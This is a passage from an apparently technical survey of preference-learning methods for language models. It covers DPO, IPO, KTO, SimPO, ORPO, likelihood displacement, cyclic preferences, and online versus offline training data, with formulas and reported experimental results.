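The constant *c*₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, while *c*₂ and *c*₃ measure noise between responses to the same prompt. If the total number of rollouts *BG* is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the *c*₁ term grows and the *c*₃ term shrinks. The best group size is 1 + √(*c*₃/*c*₁).

Zhou and colleagues concluded that each task and model has one best group size, whatever the budget, but their evidence is thin. On school mathematics, a group size of 32 was best at four of five checkpoints, but most differences were not statistically significant. On harder problems, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 at two budgets and 128 at the largest, and all the accuracies were between 74.9% and 78.2%. Gong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later found that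 the best size varies between datasets and during training. They re-estimate the best size about every 50 steps, and models trained this way outperformed those trained with fixed group sizes.

Even within one batch, different prompts need different group sizes. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 responses are enough to obtain 95% of GRPO's large-group gradient on a problem the model solves half the time, but that a problem it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

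## Learning directly from comparisons and approvals

Few people can write the ideal reply to an anxious user, but most can say which of two replies they prefer, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one. Policy-gradient algorithms can't use such labels until a separately trained reward model turns them into scores. DPO (direct preference optimization) and its relatives train the language model directly on the labels. In their basic form, they need only a fixed dataset and a loss function, without rollouts, much like supervised fine-tuning.

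### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links choices to scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward *r*, and that labellers pick the response with the higher reward more often when the gap is larger:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ≻ means "beats". Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of beating the other. The response with the higher reward has a 73% probability if the gap is 1 and 95% if the gap is 3. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference in reward.

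Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a labeller adds random noise to each reward and picks the higher total. Under this model, all disagreement between labellers is noise around one shared scale.

### How DPO removes the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the formula for the best policy under the usual KL-penalised objective, which contains the incomputable sum *Z(x)*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

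$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z(x)*, and the subtraction removes it:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

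The reward has now dropped out as well, leaving only probabilities that language models can compute. The last step replaces the unknown best policy π* with the model in training, π_θ, and maximises the probability of the labels in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big)\big], \qquad u_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

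The log-ratios *u_w* and *u_l* measure how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of each response.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 1, both relative to the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the modelled preference is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the modelled preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

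With β this small, a confident preference requires a large change in the model. A modelled preference of 95% needs a gap of about 29 between the log-ratios, which means the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about six-trillion-fold. Spread over 500 tokens, that is growth of only about 6% per token.

Gradient descent on the loss raises log π_θ(*y_w*) and lowers log π_θ(*y_l*) with a weight of β σ(−margin), which shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the model degenerate.

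DPO keeps two networks in memory, the policy and the frozen reference model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they take about 126 GB, half of what PPO needs. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single messages.

The DPO loss constrains only the responses in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the reference model assigns three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the only labelled comparison, the first answer beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer and sometimes gives the first has the lowest possible loss, even if it gives the third answer 99% of the time. The original objective would keep the third answer's probability at zero, because the KL penalty for using it is infinite. Training on freshly sampled responses reduces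 this risk, since labellers then see what the model has begun to write.

### Variants of DPO

Each of the four best-known variants changes one of DPO's assumptions.

| Method | Data | Reference model | Intended case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Labels that mostly fit one scale |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Unanimous labels, or very few per pair |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down records |
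| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | Limited memory, responses of unequal length |
| ORPO | Preference pairs with a chosen answer worth imitating | No | A model without supervised fine-tuning |

### IPO for near-certain labels

DPO's loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. If every labeller prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model fits only with an infinite gap, and the best policy never gives B, whatever the value of β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out that small samples cause the same problem. If 80% of people would prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. A separate reward model suffers less because in practice it underfits such labels, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

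IPO (identity preference optimization) gives the gap between the two log-ratios a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The pair in the earlier example has a gap of 3, so IPO would widen it, but IPO would narrow a gap of 7. If two answers, A and B, start out equally likely and everyone prefers A, IPO settles at 99.3% for A when β is 0.1 and at 62% when β is 1. DPO moves toward 100% in both cases.

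Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) tested it on real chat data, training 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with DPO and IPO and comparing their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2. IPO did worse than DPO when training started from a model fine-tuned on public data, winning 11.8% of the comparisons to DPO's 15.1% after a correction for length. Developers can also limit overfitting by stopping training early, which may be why IPO's theoretical advantage didn't show.

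### KTO for single approvals

A user who presses a thumbs-up button has usually seen only one reply, so there is no pair. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, takes its name and the shape of its loss from two psychologists' theory of how people perceive gains and losses. It uses the same log-ratio as DPO, *r*_θ = log(π_θ/π_ref), but compares it with a reference point *z*₀ instead of with a second response:

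$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for an approved response} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big] & \text{for a disapproved one} \end{cases}$$

The reference point, *z*₀, is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. To estimate it with little compute, KTO matches each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt and averages the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. If training raises the probability of all responses, *z*₀ rises too and the loss for approved responses doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes approved responses from others.

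The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approvals a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of disapprovals. With 1,000 approvals and 10,000 disapprovals, each approval would count 10 to 15 times as much as a disapproval. They suggest giving disapprovals the greater total weight for tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more, such as preventing toxic replies.

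KTO performed well even when pairs were missing. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO, with 90% of the approved responses removed, still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, a Mistral model was trained with KTO on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Its answers beat the dataset's own answers in 63% of comparisons, against 60% for DPO, although the error margins of nearly four points overlap.

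KTO's loss is flat at both extremes, so a response whose log-ratio is already very high or very low hardly affects the model. This protects against mislabelled examples, such as an accidental thumbs-up on a reply that the model has firmly learned to avoid, but it can also keep the model from learning from correct labels on difficult cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data when the model underfits in this way. When pairs are available, they expect DPO to do better if the labels are clean and consistent, and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory.

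Part of their argument is that DPO can favour an answer that most labellers reject. If 60% prefer A to B, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 14, so the model still gives B more often. The KL penalty is meant to have this effect, which matters less at common settings such as β = 0.1. There the multiplier is about 58, so B stays ahead only if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1.

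Approvals can also depend on the difficulty of the question and the user's mood. In a comparison, these affect both responses alike because the responses share a prompt. But a thumbs-down on a single response may reflect a request that no reply could have satisfied, and KTO can't correct for that because it uses the same reference point for the whole batch.

### SimPO and ORPO without a reference model

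DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses this average as the reward and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ:

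$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −60. The rejected response is more likely as a whole, but its average log-probability per token is −1.2, lower than the chosen response's −0.8. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the value inside σ is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, which gives the same loss of 0.55 as in the DPO example. Meng and colleagues found that models drifted towards longer and worse answers without the division by length.

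SimPO drops the reference model, which saves 70 to 140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. SimPO's loss does not keep the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues measured little drift, which they credit to a low learning rate and varied data. Those conditions are weaker protection for a developer who wants to change only how a model declines requests.

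SimPO won 21.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO won 15.1%. These 2024 results are from small models, and Lambert's doubts about how much the choice among DPO variants matters apply to them.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also changes when preference training happens. DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning, while ORPO combines the two in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_w + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right]$$

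Here *p_w* and *p_l* are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses. The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second penalises the rejected one. *ORPO* (2024) uses odds because they suppress rejected responses less severely than plain probabilities would. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the odds are 4 and 0.67, a ratio of 6. With plain probabilities, the rejected response would have to fall to 0.13 to reach the same ratio. Pushing it that low could make a model that is still learning the basic format of an answer lose useful wording, since good and bad answers share most of their wording.

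The imitation term makes ORPO depend on the quality of the chosen answers. DPO can learn from a pair of mediocre answers as long as one is better, but ORPO also trains the model to reproduce the better one. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that ORPO lowered a Mistral-based model's score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 36.5%, while DPO raised it to 40.0% and KTO to 53.5%. However, they started from a fine-tuned model, and ORPO is meant for models that have not yet been fine-tuned.

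### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other answers, which is harmless if they are as good as the chosen one, but they can also mean the opposite.

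In the simplest experiment, models answered in one word whether they agreed with a statement, and each model was trained with DPO on a single prompt. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

This happens because of how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far and each candidate word as lists of numbers, and it scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When trained to prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the representation of the text in the direction "No" minus "Never". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−4, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 1), where the first number stands for agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" largely cancels the negative meaning they share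 and leaves (1, 2). A small step in that direction changes the scores in the proportions −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". The score for "No" increases relative to "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" increases relative to both.

Training two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts also made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. The models were then trained on these pairs, with no competing goal of being helpful. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

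Some decline is to be expected even when training goes well. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument based on the average log-ratio. For responses that the reference model itself would write, this average equals a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it can't be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

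Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, which makes those answers typical of what it writes. Training that moves the model away from the reference model then tends to lower the probability of those answers. This drop alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong, so developers need to check what the model writes in place of the chosen answers.

Researchers have proposed changes to the data, to the loss and to the penalty. Razin and colleagues remove pairs that the model represents too similarly, using a measure called the CHES score:

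$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

*H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicted a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability, while the number of differing characters or words did not. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals, so a developer can get some of the benefit just by choosing pairs that differ in the behaviour at issue. Pairs in common datasets don't always differ in this way. *DPO-Shift* (2025) traces displacement partly to collections such as UltraFeedback, in which several models answer the same prompt and the two selected answers may be close in meaning.

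Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen answers also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely stops the probability of the chosen answers from falling. The model still got worse at tasks outside the training data, so keeping that probability steady does not rule out side effects.

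In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) change DPO's KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss would be the same if the KL penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of its original probability if some response outside the dataset earns at least as much reward. The KL penalty for a single response is lowest at that ratio.

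Their remedy is a penalty that is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, each response has its own β, which doubles if the response's probability halves. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO but performed comparably, which fits the view that much displacement is harmless on a task like summarising.

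### Preferences that form a cycle

No reward can describe some sets of preferences. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three labellers, each of them perfectly consistent. Applied to tone, reply A might be brief, B warm and C thorough:

| Labeller | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose two of three raters prefer reply A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward that matched these majorities would have to satisfy *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A), which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three replies the same reward, so DPO leaves the model unchanged. IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but its best policy depends on each reply's average win rate against the other replies in the data. Those averages are all 50% here, so IPO also leaves the model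 unchanged.

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single reward. It trains a preference model 𝒫, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a labeller prefers the first. It then looks for a policy that does well against the strongest possible opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

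The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the example, if the KL penalty is negligible, both players give each reply a third of the time. No other policy beats this one more than half the time. A model that always chose A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with C.

Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of summary comparisons against a conventionally trained one. But Nash training is a harder optimisation problem, because each player's best move changes as the other learns, and it needs small updates to converge.

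Self-play simplifies the search by using the model as its own opponent. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that minimising IPO's loss on fresh preference data amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. IPO therefore handles cycles better when its comparisons are updated as the model changes. If the model drifts towards A, replies like C start to win, and training pushes it back. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which treats safety training as a game, uses IPO in one version because IPO has a bounded objective and can represent cycles.

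SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) is also called self-play, but it learns from human-written answers rather than preference labels. It treats the human answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, then applies a DPO-style loss with the previous version of the model as the reference. It can only bring the model up to the standard of the human answers.

A random mixture may be an acceptable compromise for tone, where each style pleases some users. For refusals, it would mean the same dangerous request sometimes succeeds, so a user who is refused could ask again. If labellers disagree about where to refuse, a written policy that settles the question works better than an equilibrium between their views.

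### Labels for tone and refusals

Comparisons suit tone because people can recognise a better reply more easily than they can define one. Developers still use them for this purpose even where verifiers provide most of the training signal. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek first trained a reasoning model on checkable answers alone, and found that it mixed languages and wrote poorly. For DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, the company added later stages of supervised fine-tuning and preference-based learning to improve the writing.

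Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes a shift from human labellers to language model judges, which are cheaper and more consistent but have biases of their own, such as favouring long answers. Song also considers one overall judgement per response sufficient for short tasks but inadequate for long, multi-step ones, where good and bad parts are mixed. By that standard, one judgement is enough for a chat reply of a few sentences.

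Preference data for refusals needs more care. Labellers will often be unanimous when comparing a refusal with a harmful answer, and unanimous preferences let DPO's margin grow without limit, but not IPO's. Pairs of two refusals may help to teach politeness, but they risk the displacement that Razin and colleagues measured. The dataset also needs harmless requests for which the helpful answer is chosen, because a model trained only on pairs where the refusal is chosen may learn to refuse too much.

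Thumbs-up and thumbs-down records are most useful once a product has users, since each conversation produces at most one label for one reply. KTO can learn from these labels without asking anyone to compare alternatives. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to models that generate text by gradual refinement instead of word by word. Approvals alone are a poor guide to refusals, because a user who wanted a dangerous answer will disapprove of a correct refusal.

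There are many of these methods but little evidence for choosing among them for tone or refusals. Meng and colleagues compared them on general instructions, and Ethayarajh and colleagues on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming. Razin and colleagues measured refusals directly, but they tested changes to the data and an added loss term more thoroughly than they tested rival algorithms. The largest gains in their refusal experiments came from changing the preference pairs.

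## Stored responses versus fresh ones

A preference dataset records judgements of responses that a particular model wrote at a particular time, but training then changes the model. For example, an assistant that used to answer anxious users too briefly may begin to lecture them, and the stored pairs contain no lectures. The loss can keep falling while the lecturing gets worse. If developers sample fresh responses from the current model and have them judged, the training data will include lectures marked as worse than other responses. This is true of DPO, IPO or any other loss, so developers can choose the source of the responses separately from the algorithm.

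### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the stored responses represent the responses that a trained policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference model wrote the stored responses, and prove that offline DPO and IPO then need global coverage. This means that some constant *C* satisfies, for every possible policy π,

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

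If the reference model gives some answer once in a million times, *C* is at least a million, because another policy might give that answer every time. The upper bound on the distance between DPO's policy and the best one grows in proportion to *C*. Online reinforcement learning needs the condition only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, and the constant can be far smaller for these policies.

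Suppose a borderline medical question has three possible answers: a curt refusal, a refusal that says where to get help, and compliance. The reference model gives each refusal half the time and never complies, so the stored pairs compare only refusals. The best policy under the penalised objective, with β = 0.1, gives the curt refusal 27% of the time and the helpful refusal 73%. Suppose DPO instead learns a policy whose implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), is 0.1 too low for both refusals. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the loss is at its minimum. But both probabilities are multiplied by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the remaining 63% goes to compliance.

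Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model complies one time in a million, a policy that always complies has a KL divergence of 13.8 from it, which is a penalty of about 1.4 points of reward at β = 0.1. Online training applies this penalty as soon as compliant answers appear among the samples, but offline DPO can't because its dataset contains no such answers. The online guarantee is still loose at this setting. With learned rewards between −1 and 1, it only limits the KL divergence to 20, so a reward model that badly overrates compliance could still ruin the policy.

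Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, HyPO, which applies DPO's loss to stored pairs and computes a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarising Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. Some of the benefit of fresh responses is therefore available without collecting new judgements.

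Another advantage of fresh labelled responses is that their coverage improves as the policy does. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a simplified model in which the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. To get within a distance ε of the best policy, offline DPO needs on the order of *C*/ε² comparisons, where *C* is a related coverage constant. Online DPO needs only on the order of *C* times a logarithm of 1/ε, because each batch moves it closer to the best policy and so makes the next batch more informative. With *C* = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and a starting distance of 10, offline DPO needs about a million comparisons and online DPO about 46,000, ignoring constants.

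### The 2024 dispute over DPO and PPO

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether DPO had made PPO unnecessary. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that DPO led many academic benchmarks while products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. Tuning explains part of the contradiction. On introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% within five attempts after supervised fine-tuning. PPO with basic settings reduced this to 18.0%, so a team that tried only those settings would have concluded that PPO did harm. With normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model, PPO reached 44.4%.

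Xu and colleagues also ran one of the few comparisons on safety. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on pairs of responses ranked with safety ahead of helpfulness, and used separate models to judge the results.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
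| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and another round of DPO begins. Fresh responses closed the safety gap but not the helpfulness gap. A model that refuses too much would produce the same pattern, but the experiment did not measure refusals separately. Removing stored pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe also helped a great deal, raising offline DPO to 95.8% on safety but making it somewhat less helpful.

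On competition programming, the fine-tuned Code Llama model solved 15.2% of test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2% and offline DPO lowered it to zero.

Most comparisons of PPO and DPO changed both the loss and the data. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes, PPO trains on responses from the current policy and DPO on stored ones, so either difference could explain a gap between them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) treats sampling fresh responses and pushing probability away from bad ones as two ways to concentrate probability on a few good responses instead of spreading it over many. Song and colleagues read its results as favouring a combination of the two, which amounts to a DPO-style loss on fresh responses.

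Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the effect of the response source from that of the loss by using the same IPO loss throughout. The offline runs used stored pairs. The online runs used fresh responses labelled by a preference model trained on those same pairs, so neither setup had extra human judgements. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better on all four datasets. The difference in peak performance was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat.

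They then saved everything that an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained a new model on it offline. This dataset had the same coverage as the online run, yet on three of the four datasets it did little better than the original stored pairs, so coverage of the whole dataset can't be the full explanation. Timing also matters, because a policy learns most from comparisons between responses it is still likely to write. When both responses in each stored pair came from the final, much stronger online policy, the offline model improved only slightly on its starting point. Stored pairs worked better when their responses resembled what the starting model would write.

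### Freshness against choice of loss

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied both the freshness of the responses and the loss. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generates responses. Online training updates this model at every step, semi-online training every few steps, and offline training never. The offline responses therefore came from the starting model and were out of date only because the model in training had changed.

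For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained on pairs of one random correct response and one random incorrect response. For general instructions, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on pairs of the best and worst. GRPO used the same rewards but omitted its usual division by response length. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4-1106 as the judge.

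| Training | Steps between weight updates | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | No updates | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Using fresh responses instead of stored ones mattered more than the choice between the online DPO and GRPO losses. Moving from stored to fresh responses added 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval, while replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered the scores by 0.6 and 8 points. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than the standard errors. On Arena-Hard, another set of instructions, which of the two scored higher depended on the judge. Online DPO led 62.8 to 59.1 with GPT-4-1106 as judge, and GRPO led 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o. Offline DPO was well behind under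 both judges, at 39.4 and 38.2.

The mathematics comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the online and semi-online DPO runs also replaced the reference model with newer versions during training, while the offline run kept the original. Without these replacements, online DPO could collapse into very short responses. The instruction runs all kept the original reference model, so their larger gap is better evidence that fresh responses help. The reported standard errors reflect variation between sampled answers, not between training runs, and all the runs started from the same model.

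The size of the gap probably depends on the set-up. The instruction runs used only 1,000 prompts, and 1,500 steps amount to about 48 passes through them. The offline run reused the same responses on every pass, while the online run generated new ones. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller gap with a similar Llama model but a different dataset and reward model. Their model's AlpacaEval win rate was 32.0% before training, 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO and 45.4% after three rounds of online DPO. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the offline model scored slightly higher, at 57.2 against 55.5, so an advantage on general instructions may not carry over to honesty.

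The 2025 results settle part of the earlier dispute by showing that much of DPO's apparent weakness came from stored responses. DPO performed about as well as a policy-gradient algorithm once both had fresh ones. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: as fresh samples come to cover everything the policy generates, the implicit objective of online DPO approaches that of reinforcement learning with a reward model. Online DPO then also inherits the reward model's errors.

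But Lanchantin and colleagues did not test PPO or programming, where iterative DPO had failed even though test cases gave nearly perfect labels. In Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO, the responses for the introductory programming problems were only partly fresh, because a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen response when all five of the model's sampled programs failed. It is unclear whether fully online DPO would match PPO on tasks that the model rarely solves.

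### Stale rollouts and truncated importance sampling

For systems that generate rollouts and train at the same time, *Stale but Stable* (2026) measures staleness by the log of the ratio between each token's probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the policy that generated it. Delay affects this ratio, but so do low-precision arithmetic, differences in GPU code, and routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network.

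Truncated importance sampling weights each token by the ratio itself, but caps the weight at a constant *c*:

$$w_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; c\right)$$

Here π_gen is the policy that generated the response. The trainer uses *w_t* much as CISPO uses its capped ratio. If a token's probability has risen from 1% to 4%, its exact weight is 4, but a cap of *c* = 2 halves it. Capping introduces some bias, but it prevents any single token from dominating the update.

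Importance weights can only correct how much each sampled response counts. If the old policy never produced a kind of response that the new one favours, such as a lecture, there is nothing to reweight, so very stale data has the same coverage problem as a stored dataset. *Stale but Stable* reports that training with fixed clipping limits becomes fragile as staleness grows, and that adjusting the limits to the measured staleness improved results in high-staleness runs. The best version used GSPO, which clips whole responses.

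How much delay an algorithm tolerates depends partly on its loss:

- **DPO** has no term for the policy that wrote the responses, so it needs no correction. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, it lost nothing with 100 steps between weight updates. On instructions it worked with 10 steps but was unstable with 100.
- **IPO** coped with light shuffling of online data in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but performance fell sharply with more.
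- **PPO** corrects for small differences with its clipped ratio, and in practice developers usually limit it to several updates before refreshing the generating copy.
- **GRPO** borrows PPO's ratio, but Lanchantin and colleagues argue that the proof behind it assumes a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives the whole response one advantage. They ran GRPO only with fresh responses, so their results can't show whether it tolerates less delay than DPO.

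A limit stated in steps doesn't transfer well between tasks. In the instruction runs, 100 steps meant about three passes through the prompts, and the KL coefficient was a tenth of the one used in the mathematics runs, so the policy could move further in the same number of steps. The probability ratio or KL divergence between the policy that generated the responses and the one being trained measures staleness more directly.

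When rollouts are slow, some delay between generating responses and training on them is worth accepting. An agent may spend minutes waiting for web pages to load or programs to run, and semi-online training lets the model keep learning from finished attempts in the meantime.

### When stored responses are the better choice

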